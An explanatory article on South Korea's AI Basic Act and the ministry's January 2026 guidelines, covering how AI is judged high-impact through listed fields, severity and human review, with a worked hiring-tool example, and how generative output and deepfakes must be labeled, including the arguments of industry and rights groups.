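# South Korea's guidelines on high-impact AI and on labeling AI output under the AI Basic Act

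## The AI Basic Act and the drafting of its guidelines, December 2024 to December 2025

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry through support for research, training data, data centers and small firms. A shorter part places duties on companies that offer high-impact AI or generative AI, which produces text, sound, images or video. High-impact AI is AI that is used in a field listed in the Act and may seriously affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research center, lists ten such fields, from energy supply to the assessment of schoolchildren, and an eleventh item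 lets the government add others by decree.

The articles that contain these duties are brief and do not specify how serious an effect must be for a system to count as high-impact, or whether an invisible watermark is a sufficient label. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, answers such questions in guidelines. Its determination guideline explains how to decide whether a system is high-impact AI, and its transparency guideline explains how to tell people that a service uses AI and how to label generative AI output.

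The Act resembles the European Union's AI Act in covering every sector with one set of rules, but its duties are lighter. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article by a Seoul National University professor, attributes that choice partly to the ministry's wish to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and partly to the need to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers who wanted strict safeguards. A year later, the ministry, those groups and lawmakers, and industry argued over the guidelines.

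### Who owes what to whom

The Act places its duties on AI business operators, which it divides into developers and deployers. According to Article 2, as quoted by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a developer develops and provides AI, while a deployer uses a developer's AI to provide its own AI product or service. A user is anyone who receives such a product or service. An affected person is anyone whose life, physical safety or basic rights the product or service significantly affects, whether or not they use it.

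Suppose one company trains a credit-scoring model, a second builds loan-screening software on it, and a bank buys the software and turns down an applicant. The first company is a developer and the second a deployer. The ministry's 2025 drafts treated the bank as a user because it only receives the software. The applicant, who never sees the software, is an affected person. Much of the argument in 2025 was about the bank and the applicant.

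Four articles matter most for the two guidelines:

- Article 31 (transparency) requires an operator to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI, to label generative output, and to make it clear to users when realistic sound, images or video come from AI.
- Article 33 (confirmation) requires an operator to review beforehand whether its AI is high-impact, and lets it ask the minister to confirm the answer.
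- Article 34 (operators' duties) requires an operator of high-impact AI to manage risks, plan how to explain the system's results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep documents on all of this.
- Article 35 (impact assessment) asks an operator to make an effort to assess, before it offers high-impact AI, how the product may affect people's basic rights.

Article 35 is the least strict of these because it requires operators to try to carry out an assessment, not to complete one. The Act also provides for affected persons to receive an explanation of the main criteria behind an AI decision, but Article 34 refers to measures to protect users.

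### What a guideline can and cannot do

South Korean rules on AI have four ranks. The Act ranks highest, and only the National Assembly can change it. The enforcement decree, a presidential decree, ranks second. It fills in details the Act leaves open, and it binds companies and courts as long as it stays within what the Act delegates. Public notices (고시), in which the ministry sets out technical detail, rank third. They can also be binding where the Act or decree delegates a point to the ministry. Guidelines rank lowest, and they give the ministry's own reading of the Act, decree and notices, with examples.

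A guideline is therefore not law, and a court need not follow it. A judge who hears a dispute over a fine will interpret the Act and the decree, and may find that a system is high-impact even if it is not under the guideline, or that a label was adequate even if it fell short of the guideline. A company that followed the guideline can show that it acted in good faith, but it has no immunity. Companies still study the guidelines closely because the ministry that wrote them also decides whom to investigate.

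The ranking also limited what the 2025 consultation could change. The ministry could rewrite a guideline at will, and the Act allowed it to add a field to the high-impact list by decree. But it could not ban a use of AI that the Act permits or repeal a duty that the Act imposes.

### Fines and the grace period

The minister may inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, according to the summary of the law in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Fines are small, with Article 43 setting a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative (required of large foreign operators with no office in Korea), or disobeying a corrective order, according to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), a briefing by the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee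 (BKL).

Missing labels and neglected risk plans are not on that list, so the ministry must first order the company to correct them and can fine it only if it ignores the order. A chatbot provider that never tells its users about the AI therefore risks an immediate fine, while one that gives notice but leaves its images unlabeled has a chance to correct the problem first.

The ministry generally defers both fact-finding investigations and fines during a grace period of at least one year from January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes an exception for serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Digital Today's report on the ministry's announcement of 21 January 2026 also lists "national damage" as an exception. The duties themselves have applied since 22 January, so a company that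 does nothing to comply during the grace period is breaking the law, though it will probably not be penalized. A help desk at the Korea Software Industry Association answers companies' questions about the duties.

### From the vote to the draft guidelines

On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced that the Act would take effect in January 2026, after a year of preparation. Within a week, on 31 December, the Korea Internet Corporations Association, which represents Korean online companies, published an issue paper titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The association complained that vague rules in a law meant to promote AI could hold the industry back.

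The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 as Law No. 20676. That month the ministry set up a team to draft the decree and its subordinate texts. The International Trade Administration (2025) told American exporters to expect the decree and these texts in the first half of the year, and reported that the minister had reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation in April. The ministry had published no draft by the end of June. Lee Jae-myung became president that month, and his government kept the minimum-regulation policy.

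Some lawmakers wanted to postpone companies' duties under the Act, and a bill before the National Assembly would have suspended several of them. The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, sent the Speaker a resolution on the bill. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reported on 1 September that the commission had urged "careful consideration" and called the duties necessary. The duties took effect on schedule.

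The ministry presented its draft decree on 8 September 2025 to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy. On 17 September it published drafts of two public notices and five guidelines, including the determination and transparency guidelines. BKL counted 34 provisions in the decree and more than 70 consultations held in preparing the package. The draft determination guideline already had the same two steps as the later text, starting with the field of use and then turning to the severity of the risk.

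The Ministry of Science and ICT gave formal notice of the draft decree on 12 November and took comments until 22 December. In its press release that day, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ministry described its approach as "promoting rather than regulating" and promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. It said it was also writing notices and guidelines to help companies comply and to prevent the misunderstanding that it was expanding regulation. It invited comments on the guidelines until 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.

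Several details of the November draft drew criticism from one side or the other. A company that asked the ministry whether its system was high-impact would wait 30 days for an answer, or 60 if the ministry extended the period once. Operators of high-impact AI would have to post their main risk measures on their websites, except for trade secrets, and keep the supporting documents for five years. The draft also spared companies some duplicate work by treating a deployer as having carried out the Article 34 duties if the developer had done so, and by counting compliance with equivalent rules in other laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, under the AI Basic Act.

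### What industry asked for

CCIA, whose members include large American technology companies, filed the most detailed industry objection in October 2025. It pointed out that the decree and some 400 pages of guidelines would not be final before December. It asked the ministry to delay enforcement by at least six months, and preferably a year, and industry got the delay it wanted.

Most of CCIA's other requests would have moved duties from developers to deployers. CCIA argued that a developer abroad often cannot see how a Korean company has adapted its model or what customers see on screen, so the deployer should give the notices, apply the labels and take the lead in assessing impact. It also argued that a deployer that uses a general-purpose model for a high-impact purpose the developer never intended should be held responsible as the developer of a high-impact system. The argument for shifting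 duties is sound for choices the deployer alone makes, such as the wording of an on-screen notice. It is weaker for invisible watermarks, which a developer can often build in more easily than its customers can add them later. CCIA's members would also have benefited from nearly every change it proposed.

The trade body also complained about procedure. It estimated that a company seeking confirmation under Article 33 could wait up to 90 days if it contested the first answer. It suggested a 15-day fast track for systems unlikely to be high-impact, or else protection from liability for companies that went ahead on a reasonable judgment. It also argued that the ministry had no authority to make companies publish their risk policies, because the Act does not require this. The November draft kept both the timetable and the duty to publish. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025), comments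 filed on the last day of the consultation, repeated the concerns the Business Software Alliance had raised in October and objected to obligations the ministry had added since.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, went further and questioned the duties themselves. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) praised the Act for joining strategy, promotion and regulation in one statute, but warned that its "blunt regulatory mandates" could undo the benefit. The Korean edition, 김 and 오마르 (2025), *통합적 접근의 명암*, argues at length that watermarks and labels are technically fragile, differ from country to country, and do not stop disinformation, copyright infringement or deepfakes. It adds that they may give people a false sense of safety. ITIF wanted the National Assembly to drop mandatory disclosure from Article 31 in favor of voluntary standards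 for recording where content comes from, and separate rules for particular harms such as deception in election campaigns. For high-impact AI, it proposed replacing self-assessments and paperwork with measurable results. Each ministry would set these for its own sector, and a national standards institute would learn to test them.

The ease of removing labels is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but a weaker reason to have none, because many people who share AI-made images don't intend to deceive and will leave the label on. In any case, the ministry could not grant these requests, since they required amending the Act. It could grant a period of warnings before fines, which 김 and 오마르 also sought.

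Korean startups had the more basic difficulty of finding out what the law required of them. Startup Alliance, an organization that supports new companies, surveyed 101 AI startups and published the results on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reported that 2% had a response plan and were preparing. Another 48.5% said they did not know the details and were not prepared, and the same share said they knew of the law but had insufficient measures in place. The 98% in the headline therefore combines companies that had taken some steps with companies that had taken none.

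Asked which provision would restrict them most, 27.7% of the startups named the certification of safety and reliability, 23.8% transparency about datasets, 17.8% the rules on identifying high-risk AI, and 15.8% the labeling of generative output. The top two answers are surprising, because Article 30 offers government support for certification without making it mandatory, and the Act's requirement for an overview of training data is one of the duties for high-impact AI, which most startups do not offer. Some of the startups evidently feared duties they did not have. This fits their most common complaint about each provision, that the standards were unclear, and it strengthens the case for detailed guidelines. Startup Alliance recommended concrete criteria for high-impact AI and labeling rules that vary with the medium and the risk, and warned that postponing investigations would not by itself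 remove the legal uncertainty.

### Affected persons and uses without a ban

Civil-society groups thought the same drafts regulated too little. Lee (2025) illustrated their objection in *S. Korea*, a report for the business daily Hankyung. A hospital that uses AI in diagnosis, an employer that uses it in hiring and a bank that uses it to assess loans would count only as users under the drafts, so they would not even have to explain their use of AI to the patient, the candidate or the borrower. Lee also reported that critics called the robot patrol dogs Hyundai Steel had introduced at its Dangjin plant a tool for watching workers. Under the draft decree and guidelines, such surveillance technology would generally not count as high-impact unless it directly threatened life or physical safety.

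Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, considered the Act's treatment of hospitals and companies its greatest flaw. In an interview on 5 January 2026, published in *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (김, 2026), Chang argued that rights should belong not only to those who buy or operate a system but also to the people it affects, such as a patient examined by a cancer-detection tool.

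Park, who is skeptical of broad AI regulation, made a similar criticism. In Park's account, the Act began as a law to protect affected persons from developers and deployers, and the ministry used the decree and guidelines to turn it into something closer to consumer protection for users, without any amendment to the Act. Because "users" on this reading include downstream businesses, a developer must protect a sophisticated corporate customer that may have more control over the system than the developer does. CCIA had made the same complaint in October, when it asked the ministry to limit the word to the final recipient of a product. Industry and civil society therefore agreed that the ministry had defined "user" badly, but CCIA wanted less responsibility for developers, while the rights groups wanted duties toward applicants and patients.

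The National Human Rights Commission delivered its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December. Eight days later, about fifteen organizations endorsed it in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. The signatories included the digital committee of MINBYUN (Lawyers for a Democratic Society), the watchdog group PSPD, the Digital Justice Network and several unions and consumer groups. According to the statement, the commission wanted the decree to protect affected persons such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants. The commission also wanted the decree to spell out the high-impact fields and to include at least the systems that other countries prohibit, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

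Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, had protested in Lee's report that the EU bans AI that exploits human vulnerabilities or reads emotions at work and school, whereas the Korean Act "includes no prohibitions whatsoever". Only the National Assembly could add a ban. The commission's last request was more modest, and the government could grant it alone, since the Act lets a decree add high-impact fields. An employer's emotion-recognition software would then at least come with a risk plan and human oversight. The November draft added no field.

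The draft decree would have let the ministry decline to investigate when it already had enough evidence or when a complainant had improper motives. The commission wanted this clause deleted because the Act does not authorize the ministry to create such an exception, an argument similar to the one CCIA had made about the publication of risk policies. The commission also objected to the breadth of the exemption for defense and national security, under which the heads of the intelligence service, the defense ministry and the police could designate systems as outside the Act. It asked for documents to be kept for ten years rather than five and for human rights experts to help write the guidelines.

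The ministry said in its November release that it had heard from industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries, and that it aimed for the fewest requirements that would serve both the industry and public trust. The signatories doubted that it had listened to them. They noted that the ministry held an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after comments closed, and inferred from its earlier conduct that the session was mainly for industry. They offered no record of what took place there, so the inference rests on the pattern of the drafts. That pattern supports them on the main points, since the ministry had already granted industry a grace period, while the November draft added no high-impact field and placed no duty on the hospital, employer or bank.

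The National Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, but for a different purpose. The amendment was promulgated as Law No. 21311 on 20 January 2026. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes it as a measure to strengthen the AI industry. The amendment's provisions on the National AI Strategy Committee and on support for skilled staff applied from 22 January 2026, and those on public-sector use of AI from 21 July. It also gave people who have difficulty using AI products a voice in policymaking.

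## How the January 2026 guideline decides whether AI is high-impact

The ministry released the determination guideline on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version a week later, according to *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules. The ministry kept the draft's two steps. An operator first checks whether its AI serves a field listed in Article 2 of the Act and, if so, whether the effect could be serious. The AI is high-impact only if it meets both conditions.

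Operators must make this assessment before they offer the system, and they must document it, Andrew Eichen explains in an article for the privacy association IAPP. Article 2 of the Act already contains both conditions, a listed field and serious impact, according to the summary in Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), so the ministry had a sound basis for separating them. Eichen instead treats the seriousness condition as the ministry's addition, because the Act's wording seems to make everything in a listed field high-impact.

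Suppose an employer receives 2,000 job applications and uses a software company's tool to read them and score each applicant out of 100. Whether the tool is high-impact depends largely on what the employer does with the scores.

### The ten fields

The examples below adapt the questions in *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a Korean lawyer's checklist. The lawyer last checked the law on 23 August 2026 and still listed the original ten fields.

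| Field | Example of AI in the field |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Software that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid |
| Drinking water | A system that controls water quality at a treatment plant |
| Healthcare | A tool that decides which patients need care first |
| Medical devices | Image analysis built into a digital medical device |
| Nuclear safety | Software that helps operate a nuclear facility |
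| Criminal investigation and arrest | Face matching to identify a suspect |
| Assessments with a major effect on a person's rights or duties | Screening of job or loan applicants |
| Transport | The driving system of a self-driving car |
| Decisions by public bodies | A check on who is eligible for a benefit |
| Assessment of children, from kindergarten to secondary school | Automatic grading of pupils' essays |

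Whether an AI system falls in a listed field depends on its use, not its technology. A language model is in a listed field when it scores job applicants but not when it writes job advertisements. The Act names hiring and loan screening only as examples of assessments with a major effect on someone's rights or duties, so software that selects employees for dismissal could also belong in that field.

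### How serious the effect must be

In the September 2025 draft, the ministry asked operators to examine a system's purpose, functions and context of use. They had to weigh the nature of the right or interest at stake and how far the AI increased the risk to it. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the ministry encouraged operators to use numerical indicators without relying on them entirely, and operators could consider a system's benefits and social acceptability.

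According to Eichen, the January guideline gives criteria and examples for each sector rather than a single formula, and operators apply them to their own circumstances. Whether a medical device is high-impact depends on its class under the Digital Medical Products Act. For decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending, operators consider whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. The lawyer's checklist is similar, with entries for severity, likelihood, reversibility and the groups affected.

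Some of these factors weigh toward classifying the applicant-scoring tool as high-impact, and others weigh against it. The tool endangers nobody's life. A rejection can lose someone a job, which is serious, but the applicant can usually apply elsewhere. If many employers buy the same tool, though, a flaw that lowers someone's score at one company will lower it at the others. Frequency also matters, because a biased model can affect all 2,000 applications rather than only those that one prejudiced recruiter reads. Because the ministry leaves operators to weigh the factors, two careful companies could reach different answers about similar tools.

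The draft also came with criteria and examples for each sector. In Eichen's account of the January text, human review is a recurring theme across sectors, but Bae, Kim & Lee do not list it among the draft's general factors. Both accounts summarize long documents, so this may be a difference of emphasis more than a change of rule. The two approaches are also compatible, since a person who catches a system's mistakes reduces the risk.

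### When a person makes the final decision

A system is generally not high-impact if a person with the proper authority genuinely reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality or the decision in practice relies on the AI's output.

If a recruiter reads every application, treats the tool's score as one consideration among several, and can interview someone with a low score, the tool is probably not high-impact, even though it operates in a listed field. If the employer instead connects the tool to its email system and automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60, the tool is very likely high-impact, because nobody reviews the result and each rejected applicant loses the chance of a job.

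Other arrangements are harder to classify. If the recruiter opens only the 100 highest-scoring applications, a person still chooses whom to hire, but the other 1,900 applicants are rejected on their scores alone. A recruiter with ten seconds for each application has the authority to overrule the score but little time to do so. Both arrangements are probably high-impact under the ministry's standard, because for most applicants the decision follows the score.

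The standard also makes a tool's status depend on people its seller does not control. The software company must classify the tool before offering it, but the employer decides how recruiters work. The company can show recruiters the application before the score and forbid automatic rejection in its contracts, but it will often be unable to tell whether customers comply. The employer knows, but the 2025 drafts treated it as a user with no duty to classify the tool.

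Eichen notes that human review is not part of the test for some sectors, and a medical device's status follows from its class.

### Whether any service qualified at launch

Officials described a much smaller category when the Act took effect. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Jie (2026) reported for the Korea Herald that high-impact AI meant fully automated systems in critical sectors such as energy, transport and finance. The government said no domestic service qualified at the time. Vehicles at automation level 4 or higher, which can drive without a person ready to take over, might qualify in the future.

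The government's statement is hard to reconcile with the guideline as Eichen describes it. A system can be high-impact even if a person formally approves its output, so full automation can't be the only test. The statement also fits poorly with the ministry's guideline on operators' duties (2026), released on the same day as the determination guideline. In one of its examples, a fictional company's product checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and leaves the final diagnosis to doctors, yet the company's staff log questions about the product as requests to explain high-impact AI.

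The same guideline uses Viewinter HR, a video-interview tool from the Korean company Genesis Lab, as an example of how to involve users. Being used as an example does not make the tool high-impact, since the ministry also uses Notion's writing assistant as one. But the ministry knew of hiring tools already in use when the government said that nothing qualified as high-impact. The government's statement is therefore best read as a forecast of how cautiously the ministry would apply the category. A company that relied on it instead of assessing its own product would be taking a risk.

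### Asking the ministry to confirm

In the hiring example, the software company can ask the ministry for confirmation under Article 33, but a rejected applicant cannot. A foreign company large enough to need a domestic representative makes the request through that representative. Eichen gives the thresholds as annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or at least one million daily users in Korea.

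The request is optional. The ministry expects operators to consult the determination guideline first, and an operator that concludes its system is high-impact can carry out the duties without making a request. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) likewise describes confirmation by the business itself or through a government body. The procedure is therefore most useful to a company that wants confirmation that its system is not high-impact.

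Such a company needs to show how people use the system's output, because the answer may depend on it. In the checklist, the lawyer recommends describing the inputs, outputs and people affected, not just naming the model. The lawyer also suggests keeping a data summary, a map of the decision process, test results, contracts, and the reviewer's name and the date. A company that keeps these records for its own assessment already has most of what it needs to explain its case to the ministry.

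Article 33 lets the minister set up an expert committee for advice. Under the November draft decree, the ministry's answer was due within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If the ministry confirms that the system is high-impact, the operator must carry out the duties in Article 34. If the ministry finds that it is not, the operator has good grounds for not carrying them out, but Eichen notes that the answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. The answer also covers only the use the company described. If the ministry found that the software company's tool for assisting recruiters was not high-impact, and the company later added automatic rejection, it would need to assess the tool again.

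### The five duties and the hiring example

The ministry sets out the details of the five Article 34 duties in a public notice, but the Act lets it only recommend that operators follow those details. The guideline on operators' duties adds checklists and sample forms.

Its longest example is a 22-page record for AI-Career, a fictional system that reviews résumés, conducts interviews and makes the final hiring decision. The ministry chose the clearest case, in which no recruiter makes the decision. The record shows what the software company in the earlier example might have to prepare if its tool rejected applicants automatically.

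Risk management covers the system's whole life, from design to retirement. The operator identifies risks, judges how serious they are, addresses them and names the people responsible. Those people should be as independent of the developers as possible, though small companies can assign the work to existing staff. AI-Career's main risk is that its decisions will disadvantage a particular group. Its fictional maker rates each risk from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, then adds the two numbers. Large-scale structural discrimination (5) scores 8, a high risk, if it recurs every quarter (3), but 6, a low risk, if there is no record of it occurring (1). A company that copied this method could give low priority to a very severe harm because it had not happened yet.

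Operators must explain the system's final result and the main criteria behind it, and give an overview of the training data, as far as is technically possible. They can give detailed explanations of results that affect people's rights and more general ones for minor outputs. AI-Career highlights the sentences and video segments that the model treated as important. Its training data includes 20,000 interview videos, 65% of men and 35% of women, a marked imbalance for a system whose main risk is discrimination. The record discloses this and includes monthly checks of results by gender, age and race, but has no information on whether the maker tried to correct the data.

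User protection includes lawful data collection, defenses against attacks, testing, monitoring, a channel for complaints and a plan for compensation. Because the user in hiring is the employer, these measures may do little for applicants. The ministry acknowledges a similar problem with AI in nuclear facilities, where an accident would harm the public more than the facility's operator. It advises companies to design protections with affected persons in mind, while accepting that this goes beyond the Act's definition of a user. In AI-Career's record, requests from applicants as well as employers also count as objections to a result. This would help a rejected applicant only if a real operator chose to adopt the provision.

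For human oversight, operators decide when a person should intervene, provide a way to stop or change the system, inspect it regularly and train the people who use it. The ministry does not expect someone to watch the system around the clock. AI-Career displays a low-confidence warning if its confidence in a result is below 0.80. If the difference in pass rates between groups exceeds a set limit, staff review the affected group's results again and adjust the model if necessary. The warning is a weak safeguard when the system makes the final decision, because it helps only if someone notices it and acts.

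The record is also inconsistent about the recruiter's role. AI-Career makes the final decision automatically, yet under its user guide, employers may not use the result as the sole reason for rejecting someone. An employer following this rule would need a recruiter to review every rejection. If that review were genuine, AI-Career might no longer be high-impact.

Like the draft, the final decree requires operators to keep documents for five years and publish certain information. They must post, at their premises or online, the main points of their plans for risk management and explanation, their measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI. The documents do not have to follow the ministry's form and can refer to existing records.

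### How developers and deployers share the work

A developer's compliance also counts for its deployer only on risk management, explanation and user protection, and only if the deployer has not significantly changed the system. In Eichen's reading, the deployer must still build the developer's measures into its own procedures and deal with risks from its particular use. The deployer remains responsible for its own human oversight and documents. It can ask the developer for the material it needs, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate.

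A company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer itself. If the software company built its applicant-scoring tool on another company's language model, it would have a developer's duties for that tool. CCIA had asked for much the same rule in October 2025. The rule places responsibility on the company that chose to use the model for hiring, but that company may know little about the model's training data. For open-source models, the ministry suggests relying on the original developer's published documentation and testing the system's inputs and outputs.

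### Assessing effects on basic rights

Eichen describes the steps of the assessment that operators should attempt under Article 35. The operator identifies the people and groups affected, works out which constitutional rights are involved, judges the scope and severity of the effects, and records how it will reduce them. An assessment of the applicant-scoring tool would have to consider the people the tool rejects, and rights such as equality and privacy. An operator can reuse a fundamental rights impact assessment prepared under the EU's AI Act, or documents prepared for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

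The Act also gives operators a commercial reason to carry out an impact assessment. Under Article 35, as quoted in the ministry's impact assessment guideline (2026), public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have had one. The software company would have an advantage if it sold its tool to government agencies. Private employers have no such obligation, so a company that sells only to them has less to gain from an assessment.

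## How the January 2026 guideline requires AI output to be labeled

Article 31 affects many more companies than the rules on high-impact AI, because it also applies to anyone who offers generative AI to users in South Korea. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, had the task of drafting the transparency guideline, according to Park. The ministry released it when the Act took effect and issued a revised version on 27 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*. Companies had complained that the Act and the enforcement decree were hard to apply on their own. The ministry therefore arranged the guideline by type of service, according to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*

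Suppose a California company runs a chat service that makes images. A user in Busan asks for a cartoon of a fox, views it and downloads it, then does the same with a realistic photograph of the city's mayor wading through a flooded subway station. The company's duties begin before the first request, and the photograph needs a different label from the cartoon.

### The three duties

Article 31(1) requires advance notice that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI. An operator can put the notice in a contract, the terms of use or a manual, on the screen, or on packaging. A business that serves customers in person can post a sign where they will see it before they use the AI. Park points out that the decree turned a duty to notify users into a looser duty to disclose. The California company can comply with a sentence in its terms of use, which few users will read.

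Article 31(2) requires a label on whatever generative AI produces. The decree allows either a label that people can see or hear or a machine-readable one, such as an invisible watermark or metadata (information stored in the file). An operator that uses a machine-readable label must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated the output. The labeling duty does not apply to high-impact AI that generates no content. For example, a bank's loan-scoring software may require advance notice, but its scores do not need a label.

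Article 31(3) covers deepfakes, which are AI-made sounds, images or videos that are hard to tell from reality. The operator must disclose that they are AI-made in a way that users can clearly recognize, and must consider the age and the physical and social circumstances of its main users. A service for blind people, for example, would need a spoken notice. Article 31(3) does not cover text, so a fake news article needs only the ordinary label. A deepfake made with generative AI falls under both Article 31(2) and Article 31(3), and Park considers this overlap one of the Act's drafting errors.

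### Why the toolmaker is covered and the YouTuber is not

The duties apply to AI business operators that provide a product or service to users. The California company is one, whether it trained its own model or built the service on someone else's. Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so the company's location does not exempt it. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess their compliance before they launch in Korea, especially if their tools involve generative AI.

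The user in Busan does not have to label either picture. Someone who uses AI output in their own content is a user under the Act, even if they publish the content for money. Shin & Kim, in a briefing on the content industry, give the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. OpenAI has to label Sora's output, but the YouTuber does not have to tell viewers that the videos were made with AI. The duty depends on whether a person offers the public an AI tool or only something made with one.

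The ministry applies the same reasoning to film. In an example that Shin & Kim take from the determination guideline, one company develops software that makes actors look younger, and another adapts it into a service for filmmakers. Both companies have transparency duties. The film company that uses the service counts as a user under the Act, and the streaming platform that shows the film has no role under it.

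A company can be a user in one part of its business and an operator in another. In *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"* (2026), 문 reports that Jeong Ho-sun, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, advised game companies on this distinction in August. According to Jeong, a studio that uses a commercial AI tool to draw concept art or write quest text is probably only a user of that tool. If it puts an AI character into the game for players to talk to, it becomes a deployer and has to disclose the AI.

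Responsibility for labeling is less clear when several companies are involved in providing an AI service to the public. Digital Today reported that the ministry assigned the duties to the business that directly provides the AI product or service. This partly met CCIA's request that deployers rather than developers give the notices and apply the labels. In the film example, however, the duties also apply to a developer whose customer is another business. In *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026), an issue paper for Startup Alliance, 정 wrote that companies remained unsure who was primarily responsible, particularly when a private firm supplies a service that a city government offers to residents. Until the ministry clarifies this, it would help such companies to specify in their contracts who adds which label.

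### Output that stays inside the service

The ministry's main distinction is between output that people see within a service and output that leaves it. For output seen within the service, the operator can label either the output itself or the interface around it.

- A chatbot can introduce itself as AI at the start or keep a logo on the screen. Park cites two examples from the guideline, the greeting "Meet Gemini, Google's AI assistant" and the Gemini logo. If the screen has little room, an explanation that appears when the user points at an icon is enough.
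- A voice assistant can give a spoken or written notice before use, and the maker of a talking appliance can mark its casing. The assistant does not have to repeat the notice with every answer if the user starts each exchange.
- In a game or virtual world, the operator can identify an AI character in its name or first line of dialogue. It can tell players about AI voices when they log in.
- Software that helps people write documents can show a logo and give a notice before use, without labeling each suggestion.

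Shin & Kim expect the chatbot rule to apply to virtual pop stars that converse with fans.

The California company can therefore display the cartoon fox in the chat window without marking the picture, as long as the screen shows that the service uses AI. It can do the same with the mayor's photograph if the user can clearly recognize it as AI-made. This concession is reasonable because a user who has just typed the request is unlikely to mistake the result for a real photograph.

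### Output that leaves the service

If a service lets people download or share what the AI makes, the operator must label the output itself, even if it has labeled the interface, because the interface label is not part of the file. The table combines the labeling methods that Park and Shin & Kim report from the guideline.

| Output | Visible label | Machine-readable label |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Note in the document's header | File metadata |
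| Computer code | Project description | Comment in the code |
| Image | Logo in the picture | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Sound | Short spoken notice at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |
| Slides and other files | Note on the first slide or at the top of the document | Metadata, such as the author field |

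For output that is not a deepfake, an operator can use either a label people can perceive or a machine-readable one. If it chooses a machine-readable label, it must also tell the user at the time of download, in words or sound, that AI made the file. According to Digital Today, an invisible watermark is acceptable for animated webtoons.

When a user in Busan downloads a picture of a fox from a California company's AI image service, the company can put a small logo in the corner of the picture. Or it can embed an invisible watermark and show text such as "This image was made with generative AI" next to the download button. Both methods comply, but anyone who later receives the picture can see the logo, while the text reaches only the user, who already knows that AI made the picture. A friend who receives the version with the invisible watermark would need detection software to learn where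 it came from.

Park argues that the stricter rule for downloads in practice shifts protection from users, who know they are using AI, to third parties, who may not know that the output is AI-generated. This is true if the company chooses the logo, but the watermark protects third parties much less because few people check a cartoon with special software. A cartoon fox poses little risk, and the ministry reserved its strictest rule for images that could deceive someone.

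The rule is hard to apply to some forms of output. The guideline's examples for text concern files, but people often copy a paragraph out of a chat window, and a label in a document's header is not copied with it. Many games also let players take and share screenshots, which may include AI-made characters or scenery. According to 문, the lawyer Jeong considers it excessive to require a label on every screenshot and nearly impossible to watermark a whole game in real time. Jeong advised studios to put a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms of use, and to keep internal records of where they use AI.

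Jeong's view is sensible as policy, because a screenshot mainly records someone's game. But a built-in sharing button also takes output outside the service, and under the ministry's rule, an on-screen notice does not replace a label on the exported file. A studio that follows Jeong's advice relies on a lawyer's reading of the Act's purpose that the ministry has not endorsed.

### Deepfakes

The photograph of the mayor needs a visible label when the user downloads it. An invisible watermark is not enough, even with a notice at the time of download. The company can also add a watermark, which would help software identify the picture if someone cropped out the label.

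For video, the logo must stay on screen throughout the AI-generated part, whereas an ordinary AI video can carry a notice at the start instead. The stricter rule makes sense because people often come across a video partway through or as a short clip. The guideline is more lenient with sound. According to Shin & Kim, a brief statement at the beginning is enough. Someone who starts listening to a recording of a cloned voice after the first few seconds would therefore hear no disclosure, although a fake voice can deceive people as easily as a fake video.

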